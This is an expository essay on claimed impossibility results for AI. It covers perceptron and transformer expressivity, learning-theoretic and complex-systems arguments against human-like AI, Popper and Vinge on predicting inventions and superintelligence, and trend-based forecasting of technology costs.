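Some impossibility theorems cover only one design of machine. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort examples into two classes. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights.

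In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what machines of this kind could not compute. The standard illustration is XOR ("exclusive or"), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, a perceptron that computed XOR would have to meet four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output is 1, so w₁ > t.
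- For inputs 0 and 1, the output is 1, so w₂ > t.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Since both weights are greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that take a weighted vote among many detectors, each of which sees only part of a picture. If every detector sees only a few points, for example, no set of weights lets the machine tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Many people came to reason like this:

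1. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute XOR or recognise connected figures.
2. Networks with more layers will have similar limits.
3. So neural networks are a dead end.

The theorem covers only one-layer perceptrons. Minsky and Papert described their pessimism about further layers as an "intuitive judgment" that researchers ought to check. A second layer is enough to compute XOR. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and an output unit responds when the first is active and the second is not. The remaining difficulty was how to train such networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in every layer contributes to the error. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s,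 but anyone who gave up on the field because of the theorem had misread it.

People fail at a version of the same task. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two spiral patterns, only one of them drawn with a single connected line. Most people cannot tell which one at a glance, but they can by tracing the line with a finger. A task that is too hard for a fixed amount of computation may be easy for someone who can take as many steps as it needs.

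The same distinction matters for transformers, the networks inside nearly all of today's large language models. A transformer converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a process called attention lets every position draw information from other positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A single pass through the layers produces one new token, and the number of layers is the same however long the input is.

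*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what follows from this. It compares transformers with logical circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Researchers have shown how to imitate each part of a transformer layer with a small circuit and then join the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit stays fixed as the input grows. If the transformer stores its numbers with realistic precision, any yes-or-no question it can answer in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of questions that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can answer using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates.

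Keeping track of rearrangements seems to lie outside this class. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person who moves the cups as the instructions come can easily give the final order. Most specialists believe that no fixed-depth circuit of this kind can do so for lists of every length. If they are right, a transformer that had to answer at once would go wrong on long enough lists. This is still a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

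In practice, developers let models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can perform a long sequence of operations with the same few layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also proved that the cup problem can be solved in a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. The table gives the results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, some of which assume an idealised form of attention.

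| Intermediate steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Only problems that a computer can solve in time proportional to n², but including the cup problem |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

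To prove results like the last two, researchers make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it writes down each of the machine's actions. To find the symbol at the current position, it adds up all past movements to work out where the machine is, looks for the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol written then. In 2026 Jiang, Hahn and colleagues showed that the result for unlimited steps also holds for softmax attention, the kind real models use, with limited numerical precision.

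A model can also get more steps by running its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews models designed this way. They can carry out every deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

The claim that "a transformer cannot do this in one pass" can be true and useful, but one pass is something like a glance, and people cannot follow a long list of rearrangements at a glance either. The claim is false of the whole system if the model can write as much as it needs, up to the length of text it can handle. Even with unlimited steps, a transformer is subject to the halting theorem, like any other computer.

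These proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, warn that training might never find them. Someone could therefore accept that a network can represent human-like behaviour and still deny that training can produce that behaviour.

### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that some feats are ruled out in principle. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, without errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

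Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program below a given size that behaves suitably in new situations somewhat more often than chance. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are suitable in each situation, chance is 1%, and she needs to do only slightly better. The required margin may shrink as the situations become more complicated, but not too fast. She also does not have to succeed on every attempt.

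Their theorem is that this task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known method solves all cases of any NP-hard problem quickly, and nearly all specialists believe that none exists. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In that problem, someone must determine from examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 whether an efficient program below a certain size predicts every label, or whether no program below that size does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

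The argument goes like this:

1. To build a human-like AI from data, engineers have to solve AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. One could give the labelled examples to the learning method, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and see whether it beat guessing.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution.
4. So AI-by-Learning has none either, and nobody can build a human-like AI from data in a realistic amount of time.

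van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that systems which seem human-like are "decoys" that careful testing will expose.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the data in the argument do not stay the same. The examples in the engineers' task come from human behaviour, but those used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance may come from any source that a program can sample quickly. A learning method that works on human behaviour might fail on some of these sources, so the proof works only if the method is required to learn from all of them. No method can do that, but building a human-like AI does not require it.

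He also shows that the proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. The mathematics contains no description of human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and prove in the same way that no machine can learn to label them. A neural network learned to do that in 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting pictures by whether they are brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is trivial.

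NP-hardness describes how hard a problem is on its worst-case inputs, which may never occur in practice. Sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, yet people solve the puzzles in newspapers. Simplified models of protein folding are also NP-hard, but AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of many natural proteins. Human behaviour has many regularities that a learner can exploit, such as chess players making legal moves and speakers mostly following grammar.

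van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they made Dr. Ingenia's job easier than any real engineer's, so the real job must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made it easier in some respects, such as the quality of the data, and possibly much harder in another, by requiring her method to cope with every source of data. The result is then not a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

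Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, the argument goes, so human behaviour includes some patterns that no method can learn, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. But the pattern may be easy to learn if the data include the person's working. If the data leave out both the working and the key, no learner could predict the encrypted text, but neither could a human observer, and an AI doesn't need to predict it to count as human-like.

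Children are also a problem for the argument. A child who grows up hearing a language learns from a limited number of examples to produce suitable sentences far more often than chance. The usual explanation is that evolution has given children a tendency to look for the right sort of pattern, which Guerzhoy calls an inductive bias. But if a suitable bias makes the task feasible, then whether machines can do it depends on whether engineers can find one for them, and the theorem does not rule that out. Guerzhoy thinks any repaired proof would have to deal with inductive bias, though he does not claim to know that a good enough one exists for human-like AI.

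Approximation would normally be the easiest way around a result like this, and van Rooij and colleagues deliberately ruled it out by setting the standard only slightly above chance. This makes their conclusion bolder than it needs to be. They write that existing systems do not meet even this low standard, but language models now answer a huge range of questions in ways that people find suitable, which is hard to describe as barely beating chance. Such examples cannot refute a theorem about how difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, but they make it much less plausible that the theorem describes human behaviour.

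### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the most sweeping claim of all. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. The summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* has three premises and a conclusion:

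1. To build such a machine, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically well enough for a computer to emulate them.
4. So artificial general intelligence, at least on computers, is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. According to Simon (2023), a reviewer of the book, a fully complex system has seven features, including a steady supply of energy that generally keeps it from settling down, a changing boundary with its surroundings, and chaos, in which tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. Simon adds that the argument can be applied to the brain or to the environment that an intelligent machine would have to cope with.

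In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rest their argument mainly on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% per round. But a gambler who wins and loses equally often has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake after two rounds, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners bring the expected wealth to about 130 times the stake, while the typical gambler has about half of one percent of it left.

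According to the standard theory of machine learning, a model that does well on its training data will also do well on later data, provided that they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds, because human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not represent.

If the condition fails, the theory no longer guarantees success, but that does not prove failure. A student whose exam covers new material has no guarantee of passing but may still pass. The gambling example also counts against the argument, because the game is not ergodic, yet a few lines of code model it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case does not carry over to real complex systems. They may be right, but then the argument that those systems are impossible to model has to rest on features other than their lack of ergodicity.

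They describe themselves as strict materialists, and they accept that a large enough neural network could in principle represent any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They also accept that a computer could run a model of the brain if somebody had one, but they claim that nobody can get one. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics, for example, would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

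This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular brain atom by atom, but engineers may not have to. AlphaFold2 predicts the final shapes of proteins without simulating how their atoms move. To match people, a machine has to produce results as good as theirs, but it may produce them in an entirely different way. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes Landgrebe and Smith to require a perfect model of the human system and replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility with today's mathematics.

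Imperfect models of complex systems can be very useful. The weather is chaotic and constantly supplied with energy by the sun, and nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but forecasts for the next few days are good. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GraphCast, trained on about four decades of weather data, did better than the leading physics-based system on most measures in forecasts of up to ten days. Landgrebe and Smith agree that partial models exist. They count language models among them and call these very effective for writing software if people check the output carefully. So the disagreement is about how good a model must be to produce intelligence, and their argument includes no theorem that establishes this.

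Human beings have no complete model of their surroundings either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can still respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. If they are right, the brain, which is made of ordinary matter, copes with a changing world without fully predicting it, and it evolved without anyone writing down its equations. If machines cannot do the same, the reason must be something other than the fact that the world changes.

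Landgrebe and Smith also point out that memorised solutions make models look better on tests than they are. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. It had also audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests do not show that general intelligence is impossible.

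They do make a testable prediction that machines will fail if testers keep replacing the problems with new ones that were never in the training data, because in their view a machine cannot handle a token sequence it never met in training. Taken literally, that view is false, since almost any request of a few dozen words is a sequence that has never occurred before, and language models handle such requests all the time. They presumably mean that machines will fail in really new kinds of situations. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are an attempt to test for that, and the best models' scores on them rose steeply within months. This counts against the prediction but doesn't settle it, because the games are still far simpler than ordinary life.

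Their "never" also depends on what mathematicians will discover. When the first edition came out, Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. In 2026 he and Landgrebe wrote that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, with or without computers. They may be right, but they have not proved this forecast.

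## The case that inventions cannot be foreseen

Landgrebe and Smith's last claim, that the human mind cannot create the mathematics needed for human-like machines, is a forecast about what people will discover. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can make such forecasts by rational methods. If he was right, people who promise human-like machines within ten years have the same problem, because they are relying on discoveries nobody has made.

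### Popper on future knowledge

Popper was not thinking mainly of machines. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks theories that claim to find laws of history and foretell its course from them, as Karl Marx did when he expected capitalism to give way to socialism. Its preface condenses the argument to five steps, which the philosopher Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out roughly as follows:

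1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

Few people would dispute the first step. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected the population to outgrow its food supply, making mass starvation inevitable. Malthus reasoned from the agriculture of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food. His forecast was in effect a claim that farmers would never find a way to feed so many more people.

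The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper defends by reasoning that if knowledge grows, we cannot already have today what we will only learn tomorrow. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957, so it would no longer have been a future discovery.

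Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said that he had one. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. To predict what it will conclude next year, a predictor has to do the work of reaching that conclusion, and it finishes too late for the answer to be a prediction. An outsider with a faster computer might finish in time, but Popper applied the argument to whole societies of predictors, and there is no one outside humanity to make the prediction.

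Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He claimed only that nobody can predict historical developments to the extent that new knowledge influences them. The capabilities of future machines depend on new knowledge about as much as anything does.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, struggling to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. He could not predict the invention without saying what a wheel is, and saying that for the first time was the invention.

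MacIntyre meant this to apply to radically new concepts, such as those of quantum mechanics, not to every improvement in a known device. *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary, lists three other reasons he gave why human affairs are unpredictable: people cannot predict what they will do before they have decided, they are often playing several games against each other at once, and small accidents can have large effects. All three affect technology too. For example, a rival company may hide its plans, or a laboratory may lose its funding the year before it would have succeeded.

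But MacIntyre also listed things that make life predictable, including the laws of nature and statistical regularities that hold even when nobody can explain them. For example, an insurer can estimate next year's road deaths without knowing who will crash.

### Predicting a result without its method

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have made the safer prediction that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a stone that currently took ten. His listener would have understood this and could have checked it later. Making the prediction would not have required inventing the wheel, because it describes a capability and leaves the method open.

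People often know something about an answer before they have it. Anyone can tell that 7,213 times 4,589 ends in 7 without working out the other digits, because 3 times 9 is 27. The same can be true of inventions. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set. More than two decades before AlphaFold2, the organisers of the protein-structure tests could specify what a successful program would have to output, though none of them could have described the program.

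The article's main objection is that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody has it now. A professor could just as truly tell a class that they cannot know the answers to the exam questions they cannot answer, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions. Induction from past surprises makes it very likely that there will be discoveries nobody expects, but it does not show that every advance will be a surprise.

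The argument rules out foreseeing the content of a radically new discovery, but not foreseeing that some method will reach a stated result. Anyone who predicts the result still needs evidence for it. One kind of evidence is that many groups are trying different approaches. If ten approaches each have a 20% chance of success, and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A forecaster could then be 89% confident of success without knowing which approach will work. In practice, approaches often share an obstacle, such as a lack of data, and the chance that at least one succeeds may then be much lower. Another kind of evidence is a steady trend in measured performance.

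Someone can say "nobody will ever cure this disease" without describing a cure, so the denial avoids the problem MacIntyre raised. But it covers every method anyone will ever think of. Unless the speaker can prove that none of them will work, as Turing did for the halting problem, the denial is a guess about ideas the speaker has never seen. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson announced that the more important fundamental laws of physics had all been discovered, but quantum mechanics and relativity followed within about twenty years.

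The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, goes further and argues that no one can even give the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. In a passage that Noah's Notes quotes and discusses, he calls claims to know such things "prophecy" and reserves "prediction" for conclusions drawn from good explanations. People in 1900 had not thought of the internet, so they could not have given it even a low probability.

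This argument is right about inventions that nobody has imagined, but people have already described many disputed feats in detail. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Progress in chess programs depended on new ideas, so by Deutsch's standard the bet was a prophecy. The timeline in *Chess and Informatics* records that Levy won it in 1978. One successful bet may be luck, but Levy also had evidence, because he knew how badly the programs of 1968 played. He did not have to foresee any particular program. The ten-year limit also mattered, because a claim that no computer would ever beat him would have been wrong.

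### Predicting a stronger player

A different argument is that people cannot foresee what machines more intelligent than themselves will do. Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence. He then tried to write one about the first human being with the same improvement. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. Vinge came to see this as a limit on all forecasting. He wrote that once minds greater than ours exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes "beyond our understanding".

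*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the advanced-AI website Arbital, explains the idea with the chess program Deep Blue. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers were not world-class players, so they could not always have predicted its moves. They had written the rules it followed, but they could not do all of its calculations in their heads. They did know that it would choose moves that tended to win.

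Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both men, the best one he could find. But he expects Kasparov to beat Mr. G, and a loss would count against his belief. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because the friend wants to get there and knows how.

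This may look like ordinary statistics. A reader in the discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict a single coin toss either, though anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads. In 1,000 tosses, heads will come up between 469 and 531 times about 95% of the time, even though the coin has no goal.

Arbital's article contains an answer to this. Suppose you give a probability for each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Before each move you have the same expectations about both programs. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue, which will sometimes choose a terrible move that you had thought slightly possible. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, while one from RandomBlue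 is probably a blunder. The probabilities for single tosses are enough to work out the total for the coin, but to predict the result against Deep Blue you also have to know that it chooses its moves in order to win.

Even a system without great intelligence can have a predictable result when its steps are unpredictable. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, which makes a room's temperature predictable even though nobody can say when the heating will switch on. Like a more intelligent system, the thermostat corrects its course as circumstances change, which keeps the result steady.

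The chess example makes prediction look easier than it usually is, because it assumes we already know who is stronger. Kasparov beat Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996, and an improved Deep Blue won the rematch by only 3½ to 2½. Before that rematch, it was safe to predict that the stronger player would win, but the prediction wasn't useful without knowing which player was stronger.

Research differs from the drive to the airport in a similar way, because the friend has presumably made the trip before and knows that a road exists. In AlQuraishi's terms, the drive is an engineering problem, whereas finding an unknown method is a scientific one and could take any length of time. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives much more support to predictions about what a capable system will achieve once it exists than to predictions about when someone will build one.

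### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents Vinge's idea as a formal impossibility result. It concerns superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if its goals are known. The proof is by contradiction:

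1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step works only if the person can predict all the decisions. Predicting a few of them does not make anyone as smart as the system, just as a beginner who guesses Kasparov's opening move is not a grandmaster. So the proof can establish at most that a superintelligence will make some decisions that no person can predict. It does not show how many, or whether they will matter.

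Some decisions of a superior mind are clearly predictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the game. The proof also does not apply to people with mechanical help. Someone with an exact copy of a program, and the same inputs and random numbers, can predict the program's decisions by running the copy first, without becoming any smarter.

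Yampolskiy says that better-than-chance statistical prediction remains possible, but he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof does not support this conclusion, because safety does not always require predicting each action. Passengers in a lift may be unable to predict which floor it will visit next, but they are safe if a mechanical lock keeps the doors shut between floors. Restricting a superintelligence that acts in the whole world to harmless actions would be far harder. This is a good reason for concern, but it is a separate argument about the range of the system's actions and is not part of his proof.

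The proof also assumes that a superintelligence already exists, so it has no bearing on whether anyone will build one or on which tasks machines will be able to perform in 2035.

### What can be known without the route

Yampolskiy's survey of replies to Vinge includes those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, a prediction that depends on its goals. Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule some futures out, whatever a superintelligence's goals are.

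Limits of this kind apply to machines that nobody has designed yet. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so no future computer can send a request to a memory 20 centimetres away and get the answer back in that time. No chemical process will turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and do not change the nucleus, which determines whether an atom is lead or gold.

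One could object that every generation has been wrong about what nature allows. The question on Arbital is why we should be the first to have the true laws of the universe. But new laws have to agree with the measurements that supported the old ones. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, and a thrown stone still follows almost exactly the path Newton would have calculated. Clarke's cases suggest that a more common mistake is to apply a sound law to the wrong machine, as Bickerton did with his Moon rocket.

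It can also be possible to predict overall results without knowing the details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact pattern at a later step seems to be to run every step before it. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into larger blocks and found simpler rules that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some of these grids without the small details.

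If inventions cannot be foreseen, both sides in the dispute about molecular machines can still say that physics permits such machines, since bacteria are made of molecules and copy themselves, and that any new design must obey the conservation of energy. But whether a computer will ever design one without years of laboratory work depends partly on methods nobody has thought of yet. The sceptic cannot rule those methods out without a proof that covers them, and an opponent who promises them within ten years needs evidence about the pace of progress.

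## The case that performance can be forecast from trends

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published an AI textbook with a chart of the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. They extended the line and predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. They could make this forecast without knowing how Deep Blue would work.

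People who forecast performance from trends can accept most of what Popper said about inventions. They assume only that new ideas will keep arriving at about the usual rate, and that performance will therefore keep rising at about its usual rate.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treat the chess forecast as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which have not been very effective. They suggest that other forecasters chose vaguer targets, such as "machine intelligence", that have no accepted measure. Chess also suited the method because a program plays better when it can examine more positions, and computers had been getting steadily faster for decades.

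### Moore's law and Wright's law

The best-known trend in technology is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the name for the more general claim that the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year. At 10% a year, something that costs $100 today will cost about $35 in ten years and $12 in twenty.

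Wright's law dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that the cost per unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number made so far doubles. If that percentage is 20%, the thousandth aeroplane costs 80% as much as the five-hundredth.

The two laws suggest different policies. If Moore's law is right, solar panels get cheaper over time, whatever anyone does. If Wright's law is right, they get cheaper because people learn by making them, so a government can bring the price down sooner by buying more.

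Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the costs known by a given past date, then checked its forecasts against later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison.

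The two laws forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year and its total production doubles every two years, each doubling of production comes with the same 19% fall in cost, as Wright's law requires. More generally, if cost is proportional to e^(−at) and total production x is proportional to e^(gt), then cost is proportional to x^(−a/g). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that even the errors of the two laws usually have the same sign and a similar size.

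Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They expect solar electricity in 2050 to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law.

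A trend can also continue partly because people plan to meet it. The American semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law in its official technology roadmap, so the trend may have been regular partly because companies were working to a schedule.

### How quickly a forecast becomes unreliable

A forecast from a trend is much more useful if we know how wrong it is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the likely error. They concede that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron", since innovation is supposed to be new.

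The model uses the logarithm of cost because when cost falls by the same percentage each year, its logarithm falls by the same amount. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage of materials pushes the cost up this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost, so the effect of the shock does not fade.

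To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average yearly change over the past m years and assumes that it will continue. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks will occur. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute K²τ.
- The estimate of the drift is slightly off, because shocks affected the past m years too. This estimate has a variance of K²/m. The same mistake enters the forecast every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large, and its variance is τ² times as large. That contributes K²τ²/m.

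The variance of the forecast error is therefore K²(τ + τ²/m).

For a technology with K = 0.2 and ten years of data, the variance five years ahead is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.3. The typical error in the logarithm is the square root of that, 0.55, so the true cost will typically differ from the forecast by a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7. Fifteen years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (15 + 22.5) = 1.5, and the factor is about 3.4. By then most of the error comes from the estimate of the drift rather than new shocks.

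When Farmer and Lafond tested the simple formula, the squared errors were about twice what it predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. They corrected the formula by carrying part of each year's shock over to the next. The last column of the table shows the result of this correction for the same example.

| Years ahead | Share of variance from new shocks | Typical error, simple formula | Typical error, corrected |
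|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 67% | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.0 |
| 10 | 50% | factor of 2.4 | factor of 3.3 |
| 15 | 40% | factor of 3.4 | factor of 5.1 |

If this technology costs $100 now and has a drift of −0.1, the central forecast for its cost in 15 years is $22. With the corrected error, there is about a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between $4 and $115. So even when a trend is well tested, the forecast may be too uncertain to show whether the cost will fall.

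Farmer and Lafond tested the corrected formula on 53 technologies. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on only six years of costs and reaching up to 20 years ahead, and the formula predicted the size of the errors well. But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a real forecaster would not have. In 1960 it would have been hard to tell that solar power would get cheaper and nuclear power would not. The test therefore shows how well trends continue in technologies whose costs turned out to fall.

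They also made a real forecast. In 2013 solar modules cost 82 cents per watt and the price was falling by about 10% a year, which gives about 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer report an actual cost of 26 cents, in 2020 dollars, which are worth a little less. This is a good result, but the typical error for a forecast ten years ahead was a factor of two, so a much worse result would also have been consistent with the model.

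Forecasts based on trends have been more accurate than experts' forecasts in at least one direct comparison. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast for energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The trend models' central forecasts were closer to those costs, and the experts' ranges were generally too narrow to include them. However, both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

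### When a steady trend hides its parts

Wind power shows how a trend can end without any surprise. Baumgärtner and Farmer split its cost into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper every year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. The total fell as long as the turbine made up most of it. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up a growing share of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas extrapolating from the total alone would have predicted a continued fall.

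A smooth long-run trend may consist of sudden steps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied the catalogues of two distributors of electronic components, covering about 1.74 million products. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the best 1% of products. They counted a rise of at least 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Of 63 episodes of such advances, 49 lasted a single year. In the three years starting with an advance, 79% of the improvement came in the first year, on average.

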